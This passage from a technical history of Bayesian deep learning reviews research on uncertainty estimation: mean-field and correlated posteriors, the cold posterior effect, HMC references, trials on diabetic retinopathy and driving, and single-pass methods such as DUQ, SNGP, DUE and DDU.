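Researchers had distrusted the mean-field approximation since 1992, when MacKay wrote that strong correlations between weights made it "no good". But keeping the correlations takes many more parameters. A layer connecting 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights and about 50 million pairwise correlations. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argued that deep networks do not need them, because users care about the distribution over functions, and a deep network can produce a rich one from independent weights.

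Their argument starts with a network that has no non-linear units, so that its layers multiply together into a single matrix. Suppose the product of three weight matrices is M = ABC. Its entry in row a and column b is

m_ab = Σ_i Σ_j A_ai · B_ij · C_jb

Every entry of M = ABC depends on every entry of the middle matrix B. If B_12 is high in one sample, all entries of M shift together, even though the weights in A, B and C are independent. In a product of only two matrices, entries in different rows and columns share no weights, so they cannot be correlated. Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers are enough to allow a correlation between any two entries of M, and showed that the matrix variate Gaussian, a popular structured approximation, is a special case of such a product.

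Networks with ReLU-like units are linear within small regions of the input space, so the argument partly carries over to them. Farquhar and colleagues extended Foong and colleagues' result for means and variances by proving that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match the whole predictive distribution. They do not claim that three independent layers can reproduce every possible pattern of correlations. They also acknowledge that the network may need to be extremely wide, and that variational training may not find the right weights.

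To see what training finds, they ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights that had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. At each depth, they fitted two normal distributions to the samples around one peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without (mean-field). Leaving out the correlations lost much information in shallow networks but very little in deep ones. On a small data set of iris flowers, the version with correlations predicted better with one hidden layer, but the mean-field version matched it with two.

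Farquhar and colleagues compared ImageNet results that other researchers had published. A 152-layer network had an accuracy of 80.0% without correlations and 79.1% with them, and a 161-layer network of another type had 78.6% either way. They read this as showing that correlations matter little at scale. But leaving out the correlations made the uncertainty estimates of both networks worse, raising calibration error from 0.028 to 0.057 in the 152-layer network and from 0.020 to 0.046 in the 161-layer network. In a third pair, the mean-field network was better calibrated, but the two networks were trained differently.

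The two groups agree that deep networks can represent the right uncertainty but disagree about how close trained networks come to it. Farquhar and colleagues measured how much worse the approximation gets when the correlations are dropped. This comparison misses any error that both versions share. Foong and colleagues compared predictions with a near-exact reference, which is the test that matters to someone relying on an uncertainty estimate. But their problems were small, and no such reference yet existed for a modern image classifier.

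### Sharpened posteriors

Both groups took the exact posterior as the goal. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned whether it deserved that status. They raised the posterior to a power,

p_T(w | D) ∝ p(w | D)^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Lowering T concentrates probability on the weights that already had most of it. If two weight settings have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then at T = 0.1 they have 0.98 and 0.02. This is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match, which Bayes' rule gives no licence to do.

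Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior by adding noise to the training steps. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) gave worse predictions than a single conventionally trained network. Sharpening the posterior by lowering the temperature below 0.1 gave better predictions, and the advantage lasted down to T = 0.0001. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect. They also found that earlier papers had often sharpened the posterior, sometimes by accident, and they knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

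One possible cause was poor sampling. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where T = 1 is the best choice by construction. Their sampler agreed with HMC there and also did best at T = 1. On the real data, neither the batch size nor the number of samples explained the effect. They had more reason to suspect the prior, because networks drawn at random from it tended to assign nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. But changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect, and they left the cause unresolved.

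If they were right, Gal's programme had to choose between approximating a posterior that predicted worse than an ordinary network and sharpening it, which improves predictions but reduces disagreement between samples. At T = 0, only the single best weight settings remain, and most of the epistemic uncertainty that was supposed to help identify unfamiliar inputs disappears.

### A near-exact reference

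Settling the matter required an approximation of the posterior whose accuracy was not in doubt. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues produced one with HMC, for networks of practical size, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). HMC simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. Each small step of the simulation needs the gradient of the loss on the entire training set. A final check accepts or rejects the particle's end point, and the accepted points are samples from the posterior.

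A single HMC sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, compared with 200 for training one of Ovadia's CIFAR-10 networks. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips and did not propose HMC for practical use. They checked the samples by comparing independent runs, which agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for film reviews. Some individual weights differed between runs, so the samples are a more trustworthy reference for predictions than for weights.

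The near-exact posterior predicted better than ordinary training and deep ensembles on familiar data. It needed no sharpening, and its results depended little on the scale of the prior. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, and attributed the cold posterior effect largely to its use. This explanation fits Wenzel and colleagues' image results better than their film review results, which they obtained without augmentation.

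Later research suggests several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, an unsuitable prior alone, and curation alone. Curation means discarding examples with unclear labels when building a benchmark, which leaves labels more reliable than the model assumes. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a wrong model or prior produces the effect only when the posterior underfits, meaning it gives too much probability to functions that fit the data poorly. In that case, lowering the temperature corrects a badly specified model, and the effect is not an argument against averaging over weights in general.

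Izmailov and colleagues also measured how closely methods that need less computation matched the HMC reference. Deep ensembles, which their inventors had presented as non-Bayesian, came closer to HMC's predictions than standard variational inference did, and about as close as a common noisy-gradient sampler. None of the methods they tested matched HMC's predictive distribution well. Gal and Farquhar helped organise a NeurIPS 2021 competition that scored entries by how close their predictions were to HMC's. Earlier benchmarks had scored accuracy and calibration, which a method can do well on without resembling the posterior.

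The HMC networks were good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but the least expected result was that their accuracy fell badly when the test data came from a shifted version of the training distribution, which is the situation people recommend Bayesian methods for. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) is about this loss of accuracy.

Exact Bayesian inference can do badly on noisy test images because it leaves some weights random. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights attached to it are always multiplied by 0, so the data don't affect their posterior, which stays the same as their prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights on that pixel. If noise in the test images brightens the corner, each network adds its own random amounts to its hidden units. If 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and the weights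 have a prior variance of 1, the random contribution to each hidden unit has a standard deviation of 5, which can swamp the signal from the rest of the image.

Ordinary training with weight decay pushes unused weights towards zero, so a single network or an ensemble ignores the corner pixels. The Bayesian network's uncertainty is defensible, because the data do not determine what a bright corner means, but it comes with a loss of accuracy that a cruder method avoids. Nobody expects corner noise to change what an image shows. A prior that included this assumption would remove the problem, whereas a more accurate posterior under the usual prior would not.

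### Ensembles, larger networks and dropout

Ensembles did well in these comparisons though they are not designed to approximate the posterior, so it is unclear whether their benefit comes from disagreement between the members. Abe and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that it mostly does not, and that a single larger network with the same accuracy can reproduce an ensemble's advantages in detecting unfamiliar inputs and coping with shifted data.

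Ovadia and colleagues found that wider networks gained nothing under heavy corruption, which seems to contradict Abe and colleagues. But the wider networks were no more accurate than the narrow ones, so the experiment did not test what happens when a single network matches an ensemble's accuracy. If Abe and colleagues are right, a good uncertainty score on these benchmarks comes largely from being a better classifier and is weak evidence that a method measures epistemic uncertainty.

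Dropout's remaining advantage over ensembles is that it needs only one training run and one set of weights, while an ensemble of five needs five of each. It saves no computation at prediction time, because five dropout passes take as much as five networks, and Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about five for both. A team that has the resources to train and store five networks would therefore usually do better with an ensemble. A team that already has a single network trained with dropout can get an uncertainty estimate from it without retraining, but should check the estimate on corrupted data before relying on it.

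## Trials on eye disease and driving, 2019–2022

From 2019 the Oxford group tested uncertainty methods on tasks where wrong answers can do harm, mainly diagnosing eye disease and planning a car's path. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) explained that such tests were needed because researchers still compared new methods on small public regression datasets like those in the 2016 dropout paper, which typically have 4 to 16 input variables. A 2016 ranking by Bui and colleagues on such data put the mean-field approximation near the top of the neural-network methods and dropout second to last. Filos and colleagues suspected that repeated tuning on these datasets had produced rankings that would not carry over to large images.

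Band, Rudner and colleagues wrote in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022, first presented in 2021) that the field had promised more reliable systems for safety-critical uses, but that "existing Bayesian deep learning methods fall short of this promise". Five of the nine authors, including Gal, were at Oxford, and the other four were at Google.

### Referring uncertain eye scans

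Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. Specialists grade photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative disease). International guidelines recommend sending a patient to an ophthalmologist at grade 2 or above, and the studies below count grades 2 to 4 as sight-threatening.

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, used dropout uncertainty to decide which photographs a doctor should see. The team, based in Tübingen and at the lens maker Carl Zeiss Vision rather than in Oxford, reasoned that a physician who is unsure about a case asks a more experienced colleague, but a diagnostic network had no way to do this. They found that dropout captured uncertainty better than simpler alternatives and that referring the uncertain cases improved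 the network's diagnoses.

Filos and colleagues turned this idea into a public benchmark. They used 35,126 training photographs and 53,576 test photographs from the United States, taken from a 2015 Kaggle competition. To test the methods under changed conditions, they used photographs of a different population in India, taken with other equipment. They trained nine networks for each method, each with about 2.5 million weights. The plain network and MC dropout used the same trained weights but measured confidence differently. The plain network used how close its single output was to 0 or 1, while MC dropout used the predictive entropy of the average of 100 passes.

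The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the scans that remain after the most uncertain ones have gone to a doctor.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 30% referred | US, 50% referred | India, none referred | India, 30% referred | India, 50% referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| Plain network | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
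| Mean-field | 84.3 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 87.1 |

On the US scans, all methods had nearly the same accuracy before referral, so the differences afterwards reflect how well each method's uncertainty flagged its errors. Referring the half of the scans with the highest dropout uncertainty cut the error rate from 15.5% on all scans to 8.7% on the rest. Referring by the plain network's confidence was little better than referring at random, and on the Indian scans it was almost useless. The mean-field approximation did worse than dropout and ensembles, which supports the suspicion about the small regression sets.

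The networks were weak classifiers. Only 19.2% of the test eyes had sight-threatening disease, so labelling every eye healthy would have been 80.8% accurate. Filos and colleagues attributed the plain network's poor result to its inability to represent epistemic uncertainty. Band and colleagues later trained a plain network with about ten times as many weights. Referring half of the US scans raised its accuracy from 88.6% to 95.9%, and the dropout network's from 90.9% to 97.4%. With a better classifier, ordinary confidence identified errors on familiar scans nearly as well as the Bayesian methods did.

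### More severe disease and a different country

Band and colleagues compared twelve methods, half of them ensembles of three networks. They tried more than 400 configurations and ranked scans by total uncertainty, because both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can lead to errors.

Their first test simulated a hospital with few examples of advanced disease. They trained on 33,545 photographs of grades 0 to 2 and tested on 3,524 photographs of grades 3 and 4. Every eye in the test set was diseased, so accuracy was the share of diseased eyes that the network detected. Without referral, the plain network missed 25.6% of them and dropout missed 13.6%. With half the scans referred to a doctor, these figures fell to 6.8% and 0.5%. A deep ensemble did about as well as the plain network without referral, missing 25.5%, but worse with half the scans referred, missing 10.2%. A radial version of the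 mean-field method, which Farquhar, Osborne and Gal had published in 2020, did worst and still missed 41% with half the scans referred.

Several methods, including the plain network and the standard mean-field approximation, gave low uncertainty to many of the severe cases they missed. Band and colleagues considered these errors particularly dangerous because the system would not refer those cases to a doctor.

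The figures also assume that the clinic refers half of the severe cases, but a real clinic would apply one threshold to all its patients. Dropout's predictive entropy was higher for a random severe scan than for a random ordinary one only 35% of the time, so a threshold that referred half of all patients would probably refer fewer than half of the severe cases.

In the second test, Band and colleagues trained networks on the US photographs and tested them on 2,929 photographs from India. The AUROC in the table measures how well the network distinguishes diseased eyes from healthy ones.

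| Method | US accuracy: none referred | 50% referred | India accuracy: none referred | 50% referred | India AUROC: none referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
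| Mean-field | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Before referral, the networks appeared to transfer well. Their AUROC was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, and essentially all of them met the British National Health Service's minimum for automated screening (85% of diseased eyes caught, 80% of healthy eyes cleared). Only the dropout networks had met it on the American photographs.

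Referral then lowered the AUROC for most methods. The plain network's AUROC was 0.55 on the 30% of scans it was most certain about, so it ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones barely more often than chance. It still classified 85.4% of those scans correctly, which is possible when most of them share one diagnosis.

Counting errors makes the result look less bad than the AUROC does. On 1,000 US scans, dropout would make 91 errors. Referring half the scans at random would leave about 45 of them, and referring the most uncertain half would leave 13. On 1,000 Indian scans, dropout would make 132 errors, with 66 left after random referral and 60 after referral by uncertainty, so its uncertainty had lost most of its value for choosing which scans to refer. The deep ensemble did better on the Indian scans, where referral by uncertainty would reduce its errors from 125 to 38.

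The networks were also no more uncertain about the Indian photographs as a group. Across all twelve methods, predictive entropy separated Indian from American photographs with an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.52, at or below chance. Mutual information might have done better, but Band and colleagues did not report that comparison.

The 2019 and 2021 results on the Indian scans contradict each other, although both studies used the same two collections. In 2019, dropout's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80 when half the scans were referred. In 2021 it fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The mean-field approximation, the weakest of the uncertainty methods in 2019, was among the best in 2021. The later study used a larger network and prepared the images differently, following the winner of the Kaggle competition. Changing just one setting of the blur filter used in preparation raised the deep ensemble's AUROC on Indian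 scans, with 70% referred, from 0.67 to 0.82.

Band and colleagues tested another explanation, that the Indian collection had a different mix of grades. After they resampled it to match the American mix, referral still worked much worse than on American scans when many scans were referred. They concluded that equipment or patient demographics probably mattered.

Using a few Indian scans to choose each method's settings, without training on them, helped some methods considerably. AUROC on the Indian test scans, averaged over all referral rates, rose from 0.80 to 0.86 for dropout and from 0.76 to 0.95 for an ensemble of radial networks. The deep ensemble did not improve. This approach suits a hospital that knows where it will use the model and can collect labelled scans there first, but it does not help with the unforeseen inputs that the original safety argument was about.

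### Disagreement between driving models

In the retinopathy studies, the only response to uncertainty was to refer the case to a doctor. A moving car has to respond by itself. Filos, Tigas and colleagues proposed a method for this, robust imitative planning (RIP), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020).

They trained networks on recordings of expert drivers. Given a scene x, network k assigns a probability density q_k(y | x) to each possible path y, according to how likely an expert would be to drive it. An ensemble of these networks stands in for samples from the posterior. RIP measures how unfamiliar a scene is by how much the networks disagree about a path:

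u(y) = Var_k[ log q_k(y | x) ]

Detecting an unfamiliar scene does not tell the car where to go, so RIP also uses the ensemble to choose the path. In its worst-case version, it scores each path by the least favourable network and picks the path with the best such score:

y* = argmax_y { min_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y) }

The last term favours paths that end near the goal G. A second version replaces the minimum with the average over the networks. The invented scores below, for three paths that all reach the goal, show the difference.

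| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst score | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on the left | −1 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −3.7 | 14.2 |
| Pass on the right | −9 | −2 | −2 | −9 | −4.3 | 10.9 |
| Slow down and follow | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The car would pass on the left if it used network 1 alone, network 2 alone or the average. The worst-case version slows down, because no network gives slowing down a very low probability for an expert driver. Like other ensemble methods, RIP cannot correct a mistake that all its networks share. It also uses resemblance to expert driving as a stand-in for safety, which is least reliable in scenes that no expert in the recordings faced.

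Filos and colleagues first tested the planner on nuScenes, a public collection of real drives in Boston and Singapore. The planner predicted the car's path but did not control the car. They measured how far its predicted end point was from the real one. A single network was off by 8.22 metres in Boston and 8.91 in Singapore, and worst-case planning reduced this to 7.45 and 8.09. An optimistic planner, which scores each path by its most favourable network, also improved on the single network, with errors of 7.92 and 8.39 metres, so caution does not explain all of the gain.

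Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a simulated benchmark for driving in unfamiliar scenes. It measures whether uncertainty correlates with driving infractions, how often the car completes a manoeuvre in a novel scene, and how quickly it adapts when an expert helps. They report that their methods outperformed every baseline on it, but claim recovery only from "some distribution shifts". Because they designed the benchmark themselves, the result needs confirmation from others.

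AdaRIP, an adaptive version, requests feedback from an expert driver when the car is too uncertain to find a safe path, and updates its model from the answer while driving. Filos and colleagues report that it adapts from only a few answers, and argue that it keeps the car safe in the meantime. Its safety depends on the expert responding in time, which the inattentive driver in the 2016 Tesla crash might well not have done.

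### Reliability from pretraining

Filos and colleagues started their retinopathy networks from random weights, whereas Leibig and colleagues had used a pretrained network. By 2022, researchers increasingly began with large models pretrained on broad collections of images or text. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied the reliability of such models in *Plex*. OATML's *Bayesian Deep Learning* page lists Band, Rudner, van Amersfoort, Kirsch and Gal among the paper's authors, alongside researchers from Google.

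They defined a reliable model as one that predicts well and does consistently well at three kinds of task. The first is making decisions under uncertainty, which includes selective prediction and detecting inputs from classes absent in training. The second is giving accurate predictions and well-calibrated probabilities on both familiar and shifted data. The third is adaptation, which includes active learning and learning from a few examples. They assembled ten types of task over 40 data sets and built two extended pretrained models, ViT-Plex for images and T5-Plex for text. Their co-authors from the retinopathy project also reused that project's code to test pretrained image models on eye scans.

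In this approach, reliability can come from broad pretraining as well as from inference over weights. Crediting an improvement to the Bayesian part would require comparing each extended model with the same pretrained model without the extension. Pretraining also changes which inputs count as unfamiliar, since a model trained on many kinds of image is less likely to be given one unlike anything in its training data.

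### Use outside research

OATML writes on its page about Gal, the group's leader, that his uncertainty tools "have been deployed widely in industry and academia". The page lists medicine, robotics, computer vision and astronomy as fields of use. It names NASA as a user, but no hospital, carmaker or product that relies on the tools.

Medical researchers outside the group have adopted MC dropout. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* applied it to tissue images. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, it improved the diagnostic performance of three standard networks by 1.4% to 2.2%, but brought no significant gain on melanoma. Both are research studies, not evidence that any clinic uses the uncertainty estimates to treat patients.

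The retinopathy trials used stored photographs that had already been graded, some of them wrongly, and scored the network only on the scans it did not refer to doctors. They did not measure how well doctors diagnosed the referred scans, or how doctors would cope if half of all patients were referred to them, so they are not evidence of clinical use.

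## Uncertainty from a single forward pass, 2020–2026

Dropout and deep ensembles, which identified errors best on the American eye scans, compare several predictions for the same input, so their computation grows with the number of predictions. Liu, Lin and colleagues at Google timed a large image classifier in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). A single network took 3.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 27.1 for ten dropout passes and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks. These delays matter most in real-time uses such as driving.

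From 2020 the Oxford group developed deterministic uncertainty methods, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from one forward pass of one network. They measure how far an input lies from the training data instead of how much several networks disagree about it. They measure this distance between features, the numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes from an image. Distance between pixels is a poor guide because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value but not what the photograph shows.

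### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, explained the main obstacle with a small problem. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. A network can classify these inputs as well as possible from x₁ alone.

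Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones. Suppose a network's only feature is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The input (1, 1000) is unlike anything in the training data, but it has the same feature value, 1, as the ordinary input (1, 0.2). Any score based on distance in feature space will therefore rate the two inputs as equally familiar.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent collapse, because ignoring x₂ costs no accuracy. Collapse isn't always a fault, either. If x₁ and x₂ are medical measurements, a doctor would want a warning about the value 1000, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so a method that prevents collapse has to assume that changes in the input matter.

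The usual form of that assumption is a two-sided bound on how far the network f may shrink or stretch distances:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖, with L₁ greater than 0

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps small input changes, such as noise in a photograph, from moving the features far. A function that meets both bounds is bi-Lipschitz. In the example, f = x₁ breaks the lower bound. The features (x₁, 0.1x₂) satisfy both, with L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1, and place the two inputs about 100 apart.

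### Distance to class centres: DUQ

The method that van Amersfoort and colleagues built on this idea, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), has no softmax. It stores one vector e_c for each class c, called a centroid, and scores an input by how close its features come to each centroid:

K_c = exp( −(1/n) ‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2σ² )

W_c is a matrix learned for class c, n is the number of entries in a centroid, and the length scale σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, an average squared difference of 0.002 gives a score of 0.90, and a difference of 0.04 gives 0.14. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and uncertainty is high when that score is low.

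Training pulls the features of each example towards the centroid of its own class and away from the others. Each centroid is a moving average of its class's features. The scores need not sum to one, so all of them can be near zero, which lets DUQ reject an image of an ostrich as belonging to neither class.

To discourage collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues added a gradient penalty to the training loss:

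λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

The gradient measures how fast the summed scores change with the input. The penalty grows when that rate is too high or too low. On a two-dimensional test set of two interlocking crescents, a one-sided penalty that applied only to high rates left the model falsely certain in regions far from the data, and the two-sided version removed this false certainty.

It is not clear why the penalty works. The function x₁ has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient, and they called their explanation speculative.

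They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and used uncertainty to distinguish these from MNIST digits. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.861 for an ensemble of five and 0.843 for a single softmax network. On CIFAR-10 photographs against SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, DUQ scored 0.927 and the ensemble 0.933. The penalty raised DUQ's score on this test from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On the clothing pictures, a penalty of the same strength lowered the score from 0.948 to 0.932.

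At prediction time, DUQ was about four times faster than the ensemble of five and 25% slower than a single network. But it took almost as long to train as the ensemble, at 103 seconds per pass through the data compared with 105, because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

### Residual connections and spectral normalisation: SNGP

Liu and colleagues published their own single-pass method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), three months after DUQ. They treated prediction as a game against nature, which may attach any labels at all to inputs outside the training domain. For the Brier score, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is

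p(y | x) = p_train(y | x) · P(x familiar) + p_uniform(y) · P(x unfamiliar)

A model should therefore rely on what it learned when an input is familiar and assign equal probability to every class when it is not. This requires estimating how familiar the input is. Liu and colleagues argue that to do this, the model must account for the input's distance from the training data, using a distance measure that is meaningful for the task. Their argument does not specify which measure to use.

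They enforce the two-sided bound through the network's structure. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which take an input x and output x + g(x), adding a correction to the input instead of replacing it. If any change in x changes g(x) by at most α times as much, with α below 1, the block's output changes by between 1 − α and 1 + α times as much as x. The added x carries the differences between inputs forward, whereas an ordinary layer could map every input to the same point.

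The bounds multiply over B blocks, giving L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the network may shrink distances to about a thousandth of their original size or stretch them about 58 times, so the guarantee is loose even where it holds.

Spectral normalisation constrains g by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After each training step, the program estimates this norm as λ̂ and, if λ̂ exceeds a limit c, replaces W with cW/λ̂. The theorem requires c to be below 1, but the Oxford methods that adopted spectral normalisation set it to 3. DUE uses 3 because it was the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The theorem therefore does not cover networks trained this way, and the evidence for them is experimental.

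The other half of SNGP is its output layer, a Gaussian process on the features. Its variance is small near the training features and returns to the prior value far from them. For a single noise-free observation at distance d in feature space, with prior variance 1, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at d = 0, 0.22 at d = 0.5 and 0.98 at d = 2. If the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as that observation, d and the variance are both 0.

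On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image. Its calibration error on corrupted images was 0.090, compared with 0.087 for the ensemble of ten and 0.153 for a single network. Liu and colleagues measured OOD detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which has a maximum of 1 and depends on how common OOD inputs are. With SVHN as the OOD data, SNGP scored 0.990 and the ensemble scored 0.964.

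Spectral normalisation also made training easier than the gradient penalty did. When *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) tested DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, training did not produce a reasonable model. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation fixed this after careful tuning, but results still varied widely between runs.

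### A Gaussian process on the features: DUE

In 2021 the Oxford group also worked on deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. The method was already known to give good accuracy but poor uncertainty. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traced the poor uncertainty to the training objective. One term that training minimises is log det(K + s²I), where K contains the similarity between the features of each pair of training inputs and s² is the noise variance. For two inputs with similarity k and s² = 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − k², so the term is 0.02 when k = 0 and −3.2 when k = 0.99. Pulling features together therefore improves the objective. In a two-dimensional test, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, which put a point far from both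 classes on top of one of them.

Their method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), uses residual connections and spectral normalisation to prevent this. It also applies spectral normalisation to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals. Liu and colleagues had not done this, and in trained networks these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

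An exact Gaussian process compares every input with every training example. DUE replaces the examples with a few learned summary points, called inducing points, and ten were enough for CIFAR-10. DUE took 1 minute 47 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 1 minute 43 seconds for a softmax network.

SNGP instead approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed number of random cosine functions of the features. This makes it a linear model with a fixed number of unknowns, so enough data in one region will determine all of them and leave little uncertainty anywhere. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 examples but had almost no uncertainty there when trained on a million. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar in both cases.

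van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on predicting how much individual patients would benefit from a treatment, using about 750 records from the Infant Health and Development Program. When the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty went to an expert, DUE's error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when the same number went at random. An ensemble of five networks had errors of 0.76 and 1.14. They acknowledge that DUE's uncertainty carries no guarantee, partly because the layers that shrink an image inside the network do not satisfy the two-sided bound.

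### One Gaussian per class: DDU

DUQ, SNGP and DUE replace the softmax layer. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether this was necessary once the features were good. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. They also changed two parts of the network that discarded information. One of them was a shortcut connection that read only one pixel in every block of four.

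After training, one more pass through the training data gives the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features z = f(x) in each class, and the share π_c of examples in that class. The feature density of a new input is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the normal density. Low density counts as high epistemic uncertainty, and the input goes to a person or is set aside. If the density is high, the softmax entropy serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

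Suppose a network has one feature, z, and two equally common classes, cats and dogs. Within each class, z is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is −2 for cats and +2 for dogs. In a softmax layer that fits these classes perfectly, the dog score minus the cat score is 4z. The results for three inputs are as follows.

| Input | Feature z | Density q(z) | Softmax entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
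| Typical cat | −2 | ½(0.399 + 0.0001) = 0.20 | 0.004 bits |
| Blurred animal | 0 | ½(0.054 + 0.054) = 0.054 | 1 bit |
| Ostrich | 8 | ½(6 × 10⁻⁹) = 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |

About 99% of the training examples would pass a threshold of 0.013. The ostrich falls far below it, although its softmax confidence is higher than the typical cat's. The blurred animal passes, and its entropy then shows that it is ambiguous. If the network had collapsed the ostrich onto −2, both of its scores would match the typical cat's.

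Mukhoti and colleagues give reasons for using two separate scores. The Gaussians that best describe the features don't generally give well-calibrated class probabilities, because fitting a density and fitting a classifier are different objectives. Softmax entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, because it can be low in one network and high in another for the same input. DUQ can confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones, because a digit halfway between two centroids is far from both.

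They tested the separation with ambiguous handwritten digits, which they made by blending pairs of digits inside a generative network. The familiar data were half ordinary digits and half ambiguous ones, and the unfamiliar data were the clothing pictures. In the DDU network, softmax entropy separated the two sets with an AUROC of only 0.83, because it was high for both ambiguous digits and clothes, while feature density scored 0.999. Feature density scored 0.71 and 0.89 with two older types of network that lack residual connections.

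In one active learning experiment, the pool held 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 clean ones. Selecting by feature density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, whereas selecting by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. On clean digits, DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy and an ensemble of three networks selecting by mutual information needed 155, but DDU trained in a third of the time.

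Their AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN can be set beside those in the two earlier Oxford studies.

| Method | DUQ study (2020) | DUE study (2021) | DDU study (2021) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single softmax network | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
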